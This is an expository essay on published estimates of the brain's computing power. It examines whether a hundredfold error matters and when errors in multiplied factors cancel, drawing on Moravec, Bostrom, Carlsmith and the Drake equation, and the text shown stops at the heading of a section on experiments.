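# Does a factor of 100 matter in estimates of the brain's computing power?

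## Brain estimates and the argument that a factor of 100 is small

A brain estimate is an estimate of the computing speed that would be enough to do what a human brain does. Researchers have made these estimates since the 1970s, mostly to forecast when machines might match people at mental work. Nobody can measure the speed directly, because neurons do not carry out instructions the way a computer chip does. Researchers instead multiply a few rough quantities, such as the number of neurons and the number of signals each one sends per second, and their answers differ greatly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible (10^13 is a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Published figures span wider ranges, from 10^12 to 10^28 in AI Impacts' *Brain performance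 in FLOPS* and from 10^15 to 10^30 in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

People who rely on one of these figures usually respond to the disagreement by saying that a factor of 100 is small on a logarithmic scale. They argue that computing power grows exponentially, so a hundredfold error moves a forecast by only a few years, and that mistakes in the inputs partly cancel. This argument has some merit, but it combines two separate claims. Distinguishing them requires defining a few terms and looking closely at how people build the estimates.

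### Operations per second and powers of ten

The obvious way to rate a computer is to count the simple steps it carries out per second. The usual unit today is FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations (FLOPs) per second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's own form of scientific notation. Writers of the 1990s more often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any single command to a processor, arithmetic or not. The two units convert only roughly. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, used a formula based on how real computers score on both measures to convert 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Counting each instruction as one FLOP would give 10^14 FLOP/s.

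By Carlsmith's figures, the V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10^17. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that leads the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers, reaches 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

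Numbers this large are easier to discuss in terms of their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 is raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2, the logarithm of 10^14 is 14, and the logarithm of 3 is a little under 0.5. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 100 by 1,000, one can add 2 and 3 to get the exponent of the product, 10^5. Every brain estimate multiplies many numbers together, so this property comes up often in arguments about how wrong the estimates are.

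On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 10,000. A well-known chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), places animals and machines by the computing power needed to mimic them. Each vertical division represents a thousandfold increase, so a factor of 100 takes up two thirds of one division.

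The same ruler measures mistakes. The log error of an estimate is the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value:

log error = log10 (estimate ÷ true value)

A log error of +2 means the estimate is 100 times too high, −2 means it is 100 times too low, and 0 means it is exactly right.

How large a factor of 100 looks on a logarithmic chart depends on the range the chart covers. It takes up an eighth of the axis if the chart covers the range of estimates that AI Impacts collected, from 10^12 to 10^28, and half if it covers only Carlsmith's plausible range. Changing the axis doesn't change the brain or the price of a computer, and a buyer who needs 100 chips instead of one still pays for 100. Calling the factor "small on a logarithmic scale" therefore only describes how it looks on a chart, and any conclusion about forecasts needs a further argument.

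### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts his best-known estimate from the retina, the paper-thin layer at the back of the eye. It is the nervous tissue whose work most resembles that of the robot vision programs he had spent years writing at Carnegie Mellon University. The retina has about 100 million neurons but sends its results to the brain along only about a million fibers. Each fiber signals whether the light in one small patch of the image differs from the light beside it (an edge) or from the light a moment earlier (a motion). Moravec counts this as a million detections per image and estimates that the retina processes about ten images a second.

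A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and matching the retina by doing that ten times a second takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplies by 100,000 and gets 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

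The measurements are loose. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A slab that size would fit into the brain 30,000 times, so the figure of 100,000 assumes a slab about a third as big. The estimate depends far more on the assumption behind the last multiplication, that a cubic centimeter of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimeter of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he had earlier scaled up from retina to brain by counting neurons, which gave 10^13 in the mid-1980s. He changed to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this multiplied the answer by ten. A still earlier attempt, which compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, had given 10^12. His estimate therefore rose by a factor of 100 in about 25 years. The last tenfold increase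 hardly moved his forecast, from "2020 or 2030" to about 2030, because newer data showed the price of computing falling faster than before.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, checks the retina calculation in two ways. The first uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to process chess moves as fast, which is a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so a close match between the two fits the estimate. This check is weak because nobody has measured that share. A share of a third would have fitted a brain estimate ten times lower just as well, and a share of one in 3,000 would have fitted one a hundred times higher. The second check uses memory. At one byte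 for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, and computers have long had about one megabyte per MIPS, which again gives about 100 million MIPS. But Moravec explains that ratio by what customers like to buy, so it is weak evidence about brains.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for 100 billion neurons works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and in 1998 nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

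### Bostrom's estimate from the synapses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the brain's parts instead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he starts with 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That makes 5 × 10^14 synapses. Each carries about 100 signals per second on average, for a total of 5 × 10^16 signals per second. Bostrom allows "say, 5 bits" for each signal, where a bit is a single yes or no. Counting one operation per bit gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which Bostrom writes as 10^17.

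Side by side, with logarithms, the two calculations look like this:

| Moravec's factors | Value | Logarithm | Bostrom's factors | Value | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 2 | Neurons | 10^11 | 11 |
| Detections per image | 10^6 | 6 | Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 3.7 |
| Images per second | 10 | 1 | Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 2 |
| Brain size relative to retina | 10^5 | 5 | Bits per signal | 5 | 0.7 |
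| Product | 10^14 | 14 | Product | 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.4 |

The logarithms in each column add up to the logarithm of the product, and their errors add up in the same way. An input that is ten times too high raises the total by 1, whichever input it is, and another that is ten times too low cancels that error. Rounding 2.5 × 10^17 to 10^17 lowers the total by 0.4, about as much as an error in the bits per signal might change it.

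Bostrom regards 10^17 as close to an upper bound rather than a best guess, because it assumes that no signal in the brain is redundant. In fact, large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a message to stand out from the noise. He writes that the true value "might be much lower", and he takes Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound. He also doubts that extrapolating from the retina understates the brain's computing power. Evolution has had a long time to optimize a task as basic as finding edges, so if anything he expects more redundancy in the cortex than in the retina.

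The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, though the same paper treats them as bounds on one quantity. In 2020, that was the difference in computing power between a single $10,000 chip and a machine in the class of Fugaku. Little of the gap comes from disagreement about measurements. Bostrom's upper figure covers simulating every neuron individually, while Moravec's assumes that a thousand neurons at a time can be replaced with something that needs less computation. Which figure applies depends on what programmers know how to write. Carlsmith calls these two approaches the mechanistic method, which models the brain's mechanisms, and the functional method, which scales up from a part whose function machines can already approximate. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

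A third calculation from the same year shows how much one rounding can change an estimate. It comes from Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's co-author on a study of brain emulation, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson, Sandberg and others. Sandberg divides the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons and gets "around 10^8 columns". Each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so without the rounding, the answer would have been nine times larger.

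### The two claims inside the argument

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, makes the argument most plainly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He grants that there are higher and lower estimates, but says that even differences of orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years".

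The argument depends on the doubling time, which is how long it takes the computing power available at a given price, or in a given kind of machine, to double. Suppose the doubling time is one year and today's best computer is ten times too slow to match a brain. Three doublings give a factor of eight and a fourth gives 16, so computers would match the brain in a little over three years. Multiplying the requirement by ten adds the same few years, however large the requirement was to begin with. The insensitivity claim is that a forecast or a decision therefore hardly changes if the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 100.

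The other half of the argument is the cancellation claim, that errors in the inputs partly offset one another, so the product is better than its parts suggest. The idea comes from Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, in which one splits a question that is hard to answer directly into smaller ones and multiplies the guesses. Students learn it as a rule of thumb. In a homework sheet in *A scalable approach to undergraduate research in physics* (2023), they estimate how many chipmunks live on campus and are told that errors in the individual estimates "tend to cancel each other out". There is also a mathematical version. In the kind of calculation that *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) describes, the logarithm of the error grows with the square root of the number of terms. Suppose each of Bostrom's four inputs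 is typically wrong by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3. If all four errors were in the same direction, they would add up to two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. Under the square-root rule, the typical error is 0.5 × √4, which is one order of magnitude, a factor of 10. That is better than the worst case, but the product is still less certain than any one of the inputs, and the rule assumes that the errors are unrelated and do not lean to one side.

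Bostrom makes both the cancellation claim and the insensitivity claim within two sentences of a single note. His figure of 100 signals per second amounts to simulating each neuron in steps of ten milliseconds. Real neurons respond to finer differences in timing, and he accepts that one-millisecond steps would raise the estimate tenfold in an unoptimized simulation. He then argues that the estimate should hardly change, because the other inputs look "too high rather than too low". This is a special form of the cancellation claim, since he expects one suspected bias to offset others instead of relying on chance. He also makes the insensitivity claim, that a tenfold increase would anyway "merely add three to five years" to the upper bound of his forecast. The arithmetic is right for the doubling times of 12 to 18 months that he assumes.

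Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose that signals cross Bostrom's synapses ten times less often than he assumed, but that each signal takes ten times as many operations to process. The log errors of +1 and −1 then cancel completely, and the estimate of 10^17 is exactly right. Suppose also that the question is whether a single AI chip of 2026 is fast enough to match a brain. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts NVIDIA's newest chip at about 5 × 10^16 operations per second, at the very low numerical precision that such chips use for AI. On raw speed, that is too slow by a factor of two. If the estimate were 10^15, the chip would be fast enough with a factor of 50 to spare, so a factor of 100 changes the answer even though the errors cancel.

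Conversely, the answer to a question can stay the same despite an error of a factor of 100, even when none of the input errors cancel. If all four inputs are too high by half an order of magnitude, the estimate is 100 times too high. Suppose a forecaster in 1998 had used that estimate to predict whether supercomputers would reach the speed of a brain before 2100. If their speed doubles every 18 months, the error moves the predicted date by about ten years, and the answer stays the same as long as the doublings continue for the few decades required.

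The two claims therefore need different evidence. Whether errors cancel depends on where the inputs came from and whether several of them share an assumption. The speed of progress in chips is irrelevant to this. Insensitivity depends on the doubling time and the exact question, regardless of how the inputs were estimated. An author who makes both claims has a fallback if one fails, but neither claim adds support for the other.

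Some remarks that sound like this argument are really about the choice of unit. In his comment on Moravec, Sandberg calls the estimates of brain capacity "fairly robust" but complains that MIPS are very sensitive to the benchmark, the standard test program used to measure a computer's speed. He adds that the figures will probably be order-of-magnitude estimates anyway, "and then the uncertainty in the measure will become less important". This is sound as a point about combining errors. If the brain estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten and the unit by a factor of two, the square-root rule gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 11, so more work on the unit would be wasted. But this shows only that one error is less important than the other, not that the larger one is harmless. Although Sandberg calls the brain estimates fairly robust, the figures in his comment differ by three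 to four orders of magnitude. His own calculation gives 10^10 MIPS, but he also objects that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower Moravec's figure to between 10^6 and 10^7 MIPS (he writes that the figure may be too small, evidently a slip for too large).

The uncertainty in the unit can also be large. Moravec replied that the benchmarks behind his figures usually agree to within a factor of two. TOP500 (2026), the organization behind the supercomputer ranking, likewise puts LineShine's measured speed within about 20% of its theoretical peak on the benchmark that decides the ranking. But on another benchmark, which spends much more of its time fetching data from memory, Xinhua reports that LineShine scored 22 petaflops, or 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second. That is lower than its score on the ranking benchmark by a factor of 100.

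Grace's remark is also about units. Grace converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS into FLOP/s, notes that a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar takes about four years, and concludes that knowing the two units to be roughly comparable is "plenty of precision". The two ways of converting differ by a factor of about 3, or two years at that rate, so Grace is making the insensitivity claim for a fairly small difference. But Grace argues that resolving the disagreement among the brain estimates themselves is important, because it spreads the possible dates over "a half-century long haze" and people might act differently if they knew which date was right.

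Moravec's reply to Sandberg also gives reasons why his estimate could be too high or too low, which are easy to mistake for evidence that the errors cancel. He suggests that because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue, which would make his figure too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have been freer to find better designs there, which would make his figure too low. These effects could partly offset each other, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. The net log error could therefore be +1 or −1 as easily as 0, and the estimate could be inaccurate even if it is unbiased.

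The claim that errors cancel out when four or five guesses are multiplied is still unsettled. It depends on whether the errors are independent, and the guesses in a brain estimate often come from the same author and are based on the same textbook and the same view of what neurons do.

In 2001, Kurzweil equated a factor of 100 in computing power with about six years of growth. Moravec, in his exchange with Hanson, equated a hundredfold gain with "about a seven year advantage", and at Grace's rate it would take eight years. These figures are similar because all three assumed that computing power was doubling roughly every year. With a doubling time of two or three years, the same gain would take 13 or 20 years.

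Whether a factor of 100 matters also depends on what the estimate is for. Sharma asks how much machine thinking a civilization's energy supply could support, takes the brain to run at between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and calls the ranking of larger and smaller civilizations robust to that hundredfold spread. An error of any size would leave the ranking unchanged, because the same brain figure divides every entry, but it would change the number of brains each civilization could support. By Sharma's figures, humanity's present energy supply, if all of it went into computing, would support about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 20 billion brains at the low end of the range and 200 million at the high end, and the world's population of about 8 billion falls in between. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, has the same problem in estimating how many AI systems with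 personalities and goals of their own might exist by 2050. One of Shiller's two methods converts projected chip capacity into a number of individuals, so a hundredfold error in the computing power per individual becomes a hundredfold error in the population. Carlsmith wanted a brain figure as one input to an estimate of training compute, which is the total number of operations needed to train an AI system, not the speed needed to run it. Carlsmith points out that the figure plays a different role there than in the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, so the few years they allowed for a factor of 100 do not automatically carry over.

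## When errors in multiplied factors cancel

The claim that errors cancel rests partly on algebra. The log error of a product is the sum of the log errors of its factors, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This is true wherever the inputs came from, but whether the sum is small depends on how the errors relate to one another.

### Independent errors

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how large an error tends to be. For errors centered on zero, leaning neither high nor low, it is the square root of the average squared error. If they also follow a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds are smaller than one standard deviation and 95% are smaller than 1.96 standard deviations.

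To see how two log errors e1 and e2 combine, square their sum:

(e1 + e2)² = e1² + e2² + 2 × e1 × e2

If the errors are independent and centered on zero, the last term is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages out to zero. Nothing else in the formula cancels. The two squares can't be negative, so they stay, and the same happens with any number of factors:

total standard deviation = √(s1² + s2² + … + sn²)

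Suppose two multiplied inputs are each equally likely, independently, to be half an order of magnitude too high or too low. Their product is an order of magnitude too high a quarter of the time and an order of magnitude too low a quarter of the time, and the errors cancel in the remaining half of cases. Even so, the product's error has a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude, which is larger than the 0.5 for either input.

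With four inputs at 0.5 each, the total is 1.0, as in the earlier example. The 95% range then runs from about 90 times too low to about 90 times too high, compared with just under ten times either way for a single input. With 16 inputs, the total is 2.0 if the errors are independent and 8.0 if they always move in step. Cancellation therefore slows the growth of the error, but each further independent input still adds to it.

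Splitting a question into parts can therefore help only if people guess the parts much better than the whole. If a direct guess would have a standard deviation of 2, multiplying four parts with standard deviations of 0.5 each reduces it to 1. But if each part has a standard deviation of 1.2, the total is 2.4, which is worse than guessing directly.

The blog post *10. Fermi Estimates* gives a fuller version of the students' rule of thumb that errors tend to cancel. Its author expects the inputs to be "wrong in independent and different directions" and appeals to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors roughly follows a bell curve. The theorem describes the shape of the total error's distribution but doesn't make the error smaller. On a logarithmic scale, averaging four independent estimates of the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, reduces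 the standard deviation to 0.25, while multiplying four independent factors with the same standard deviations raises it to 1.0.

### Errors that move together

Because the inputs to a brain estimate often share an author, their errors may be correlated. The correlation between two errors measures how far they move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors in lockstep. If every pair among n inputs has the correlation r, and each input has the standard deviation s, the total becomes:

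total standard deviation = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

If four inputs each have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the errors in each pair have a correlation of 0.5, their product has a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders of magnitude. The 95% range is then a factor of about 1,250 each way, compared with 90 if the errors were independent, even though each input is just as uncertain in both cases.

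Carlsmith gives a reason to expect correlated errors. If synapses compute in complicated ways that nobody can simplify, then dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, are more likely to do so too. Carlsmith also has the impression that experts consistently lean toward simplicity or toward complexity, which would correlate the errors in every input that depends on their judgment.

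The range a researcher should report depends heavily on whether the errors are independent or correlated. For the signals that cross synapses, Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes (the pulses that neurons send) per second at each one, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives 10^13 to 10^17, a range of four orders of magnitude. If the three errors were independent, the square-root rule would shrink it to about 2.4 orders of magnitude, from roughly 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16. Carlsmith doesn't narrow the range this way, and describes the low and high choices behind the overall budget as "neither principled nor fully independent".

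An input that enters a calculation twice is an extreme case of correlated error, because both uses have the same error. In the column count that Sandberg put to Moravec, the number of links depends on the square of the number of columns. A standard deviation of 0.5 in the number of columns therefore contributes 1.0 to the total, as much as four independent inputs with the same standard deviation would.

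Errors can also partly cancel when they are negatively correlated. Spikes use energy, and Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy supply may rule out some combinations of a high synapse count and a high firing rate. In that case, if the brain has more synapses than a researcher assumed, the true firing rate is probably lower. If two inputs each have an error of 0.5 and the errors have a correlation of −0.5, the error in their product is 0.5, compared with 0.71 for independent errors. A product is usually less certain than its inputs, and this exception requires a known limit on the product itself.

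Errors that lean to one side don't cancel. Suppose each of the four inputs is too high by 0.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 2. Together, these biases make the product too high by 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, before random errors are added. The chance that the product is more than 100 times too high rises from about 2% to about 21%. Bias grows in proportion to the number of inputs and random error only with its square root, so with a bias of 0.3 and a random error of 0.5 per input, the total bias exceeds the total random error once there are three inputs.

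A shared bias can also make separate estimates appear to confirm one another. Carlsmith reports that many estimates of this type assume firing rates of around 100 per second, and argues from recordings and energy use that the average is probably between 0.1 and 1. Bostrom used 100 and got 10^17, while Kurzweil used 200 and got 2 × 10^16. The closeness of their results is therefore weak evidence for either, and averaging the two would not remove the shared error.

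Cancellation also does little when one input is much more uncertain than the others. If one input has a standard deviation of 2 and the other three have 0.3 each, the total standard deviation is √(4 + 0.27), or about 2.1. Measuring the three more certain inputs perfectly would only reduce it to 2.0. Brain estimates tend to have one such uncertain input. For example, Carlsmith cites a count of 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, but allows a factor of 100 for the operations per spike.

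The four-factor examples compare as follows:

| Errors in the four inputs | Standard deviation of the total | Average log error | 95% range of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each, independent | 1.0 | 0 | 90 times too low to 90 times too high |
| 0.5 each, pairwise correlation of 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1,250 times too low to 1,250 times too high |
| 0.5 each, independent, each biased by +0.3 | 1.0 | +1.2 | 6 times too low to 1,400 times too high |
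| One of 2, three of 0.3, independent | 2.1 | 0 | 11,000 times too low to 11,000 times too high |

### The mean, the median and the Fermi paradox

A range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale is lopsided on an ordinary one. If a quantity is equally likely to be ten times some middle value or a tenth of it, its average is 5.05 times the middle value, because the high case adds far more than the low case takes away. Statisticians call a distribution lognormal if its logarithm is bell-shaped. The median of a lognormal distribution, the value with half the probability on each side, lies at the center of the bell. The mean is higher, by an amount that depends only on the standard deviation s in orders of magnitude:

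mean ÷ median = e^((2.303 × s)² ÷ 2)

Here 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The mean is about 1.9 times the median when the standard deviation s is 0.5, about 14 times when s is 1, and about 40,000 times when s is 2. When s is 1, the true value lies below the mean in about seven cases out of eight.

The choice between medians and means matters when multiplying point estimates, which are single numbers given without a range. For independent lognormal inputs, multiplying the medians gives the median of the product, and multiplying the means gives its mean. If four inputs each have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, each mean is 1.94 times its median, so the product's mean is 1.94⁴, or about 14, times its median. Two researchers who agreed about every input's distribution could therefore publish figures 14 times apart if one multiplied medians and the other multiplied means.

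The best-known demonstration of the problem concerns life on other planets. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars, and yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilization. People who find this surprising usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years for which a civilization stays detectable, to estimate how many detectable civilizations the galaxy contains. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the surprise comes from putting point estimates into the equation. (The first of them is the Anders Sandberg who commented on Moravec.)

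Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The point estimate for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no civilizations 21.45% of the time. The point estimates had put that chance too low by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

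The inputs in this model are independent, and none is very uncertain. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.43 orders of magnitude, and the square-root rule gives a combined standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The point estimate of 100 civilizations matches the mean, but the median is only about 9. The chance of an empty galaxy depends almost entirely on the low end of the distribution, which the mean doesn't show. Whether a particular computer is fast enough to match a brain similarly depends on how much of the distribution lies on each side of a threshold.

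Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the real Drake equation a range that reflects current science. The rate at which life begins on a suitable planet is by far the least certain, and they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their resulting estimates of the number of civilizations in the galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. They found a 52% chance that the expected number was below one, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at 38%.

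Because their own ranges could be criticized as unusually wide, the researchers also built a distribution from published guesses. They picked a value for each factor at random from the literature and multiplied the values together. The published totals ran from 3 × 10^−4 to 10^8, but the low tail of the recombined totals spanned more than 30 orders of magnitude. This distribution still gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Published totals can differ less than their inputs would allow, so a researcher who treats the spread of published brain estimates as the full uncertainty could underestimate it.

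One factor dominates the result, as in the last row of the table. The other six factors have a combined standard deviation of about 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 50 for the dominant one. Even with those six fixed at the most optimistic values in the literature, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was 41%. The result also isn't lognormal, because seven factors are too few to produce a bell shape when one of them is so lopsided. The 95% ranges in the table likewise assume a bell shape, which four real inputs may not produce. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent, and cite work by Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showing that enough correlation would affect arguments of this kind. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and bursts of gamma rays, and found only modest effects.

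Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, dispute the conclusion but not the method. They reran the same distributions and got a 26% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, instead of 38%. Because at least one civilization exists, they then excluded every combination of inputs that predicts fewer than 0.051 civilizations in the observable universe, the number at which the chance of getting even one is 5%. This cut the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 48% to 32%. Their result depends on rejecting Brandon Carter's widely accepted argument that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, so finding oneself on such a planet reveals nothing about how easily life begins. If they are right, a single observation of the product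 narrows the range far more than any likely improvement in the inputs.

Nobody has made such an observation for brains. The nearest equivalent is an upper limit from physics. Carlsmith cites Sandberg's calculation that a brain using 20 watts can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^22 information-erasing operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider such arguments conclusive, but they would remove much of the upper tail, which heavily influences the mean. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at less than 10%. Even a 1% chance would put the mean requirement above 10^19, more than 10,000 times the figure that is probably enough.

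### Biases that are supposed to offset each other

Bostrom's defense of his estimate relies on a different kind of cancellation, in which two known biases offset each other. Random cancellation doesn't require knowing any particular error, as long as the errors are independent and unbiased. Showing that two biases cancel requires knowing the direction and size of both, but an author who knew the sizes could simply correct both inputs. The argument is therefore most tempting when the author knows only the directions, and then nothing guarantees that the result will be close.

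Bostrom expected inputs that were too high to make up for the tenfold cost of finer timing. Carlsmith's later review makes it possible to test this input by input:

| Input | Bostrom's value | Carlsmith's value | Log error of Bostrom's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | +0.1 |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 | +2 to +3 |
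| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 to 100 | −1.3 to +0.7 |

Bostrom was right that the inputs tend to be high, but almost all of the bias comes from the firing rate. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. The average therefore cannot be Bostrom's 100, and correcting it lowers the estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, much more than the tenfold increase it was supposed to offset.

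Bostrom's firing rate also sets his time step. If a program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived, low firing rates save no work. With one-millisecond steps and one operation per update, Carlsmith gets 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, so Bostrom's figure would be somewhere between correct and ten times too low. If the program instead does work at a synapse only when a signal arrives, it benefits fully from the low firing rate. Finer steps don't create more signals, so they add only the operations needed to update the neurons themselves, about 10^15 per second with a simple model of the neuron. The tenfold increase from finer steps and the hundredfold saving from low firing rates don't cancel, because they apply to different programs.

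Bostrom's decision to leave the figure alone is still fairly reasonable, though for different reasons than the one he gave. He used 10^17 as an upper bound, so it doesn't matter if it is too high. But it may be too low for an upper bound if programs have to update every synapse at every step.

To tell whether two errors cancel, we also need to know the direction of each. In the 1998 exchange among Hanson, Sandberg, Moravec and others, Sandberg's neuron ratio lowers Moravec's figure to between 10^6 and 10^7 MIPS, but his comment calls Moravec's original figure "one or two orders of magnitude too small".

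Sandberg's two objections conflict, since the neuron ratio lowers Moravec's figure and the column count raises it. They appear to agree only if the comment is taken literally, which would raise Moravec's figure to between 10^9 and 10^10 MIPS, because the column count also gives 10^10. With the sign corrected, the neuron ratio gives as little as 10^6, and the midpoint between 10^6 and 10^10 on a logarithmic scale is 10^8, exactly Moravec's figure. This coincidence doesn't mean that the objections cancel, and it doesn't support his figure, because the two results are rival estimates of one quantity and differ by a factor of 10,000.

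The column count may also contain an offset. Sandberg assumes 100 spikes per second, which is far too high for a single neuron but may be about right for a column. He applies the rate to links between columns of about 100 neurons each, and if each neuron fires about once a second, a column produces about 100 spikes per second.

In his reply, Moravec defended scaling by volume and didn't mention the sign. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. He suggested that a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. But his own neuron counts in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) give a brain-to-retina ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would lower his figure by a factor of 100.

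Carlsmith compares several ways of scaling up from the retina to the brain, which has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, has 4,000 to 100,000 times the mass or volume, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's multiplier could therefore be 100 times too high or ten times too low, depending on which of these measures best tracks computing. The figure of 4,000 for volume comes from a larger estimate of the retina's size, 0.4 cubic centimeters. If that estimate is right, Moravec's figure is 25 times too high even by his preferred method.

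Moravec remarks that the retina might do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, or less. These possibilities only widen the range of the estimate. If each effect could plausibly change the answer by half an order of magnitude, and the two are independent, they add 0.7 orders of magnitude to the uncertainty.

Moravec's figure for the retina, on the other hand, may be too low. He counted only the detection of edges and motion, but Carlsmith lists other work that the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling that an expected flash is missing and adjusting to changes in light. Carlsmith also scaled up two neural networks, from 2017 and 2019, that were trained to predict the output of retinal cells. They imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure of 10^9. Combined with the smaller multiplier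 of 4,000, this gives 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The smaller multiplier offsets only part of the increase, so the result is still 400 to 4,000 times Moravec's estimate.

Carlsmith treats the network figures as weak evidence. The networks reproduce the exact pattern of spikes, which may take far more computing than the retina's function requires, and it isn't clear how much more computing they would need to cover a whole retina. If Moravec's billion operations per second is right, only the correction for volume remains, and his brain estimate falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12.

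## What experiments show about splitting an estimate into parts

Errors cancel only under certain conditions, which may not hold when people guess the inputs. Psychologists have tested whether splitting an estimate helps, using quantities whose true values they could look up. They ask some people for the quantity directly and others for a set of factors, multiply the factors together, and compare the two groups' errors. If the second group's error is smaller, splitting helped, though not necessarily by making errors cancel.

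### Direct guesses and multiplied parts

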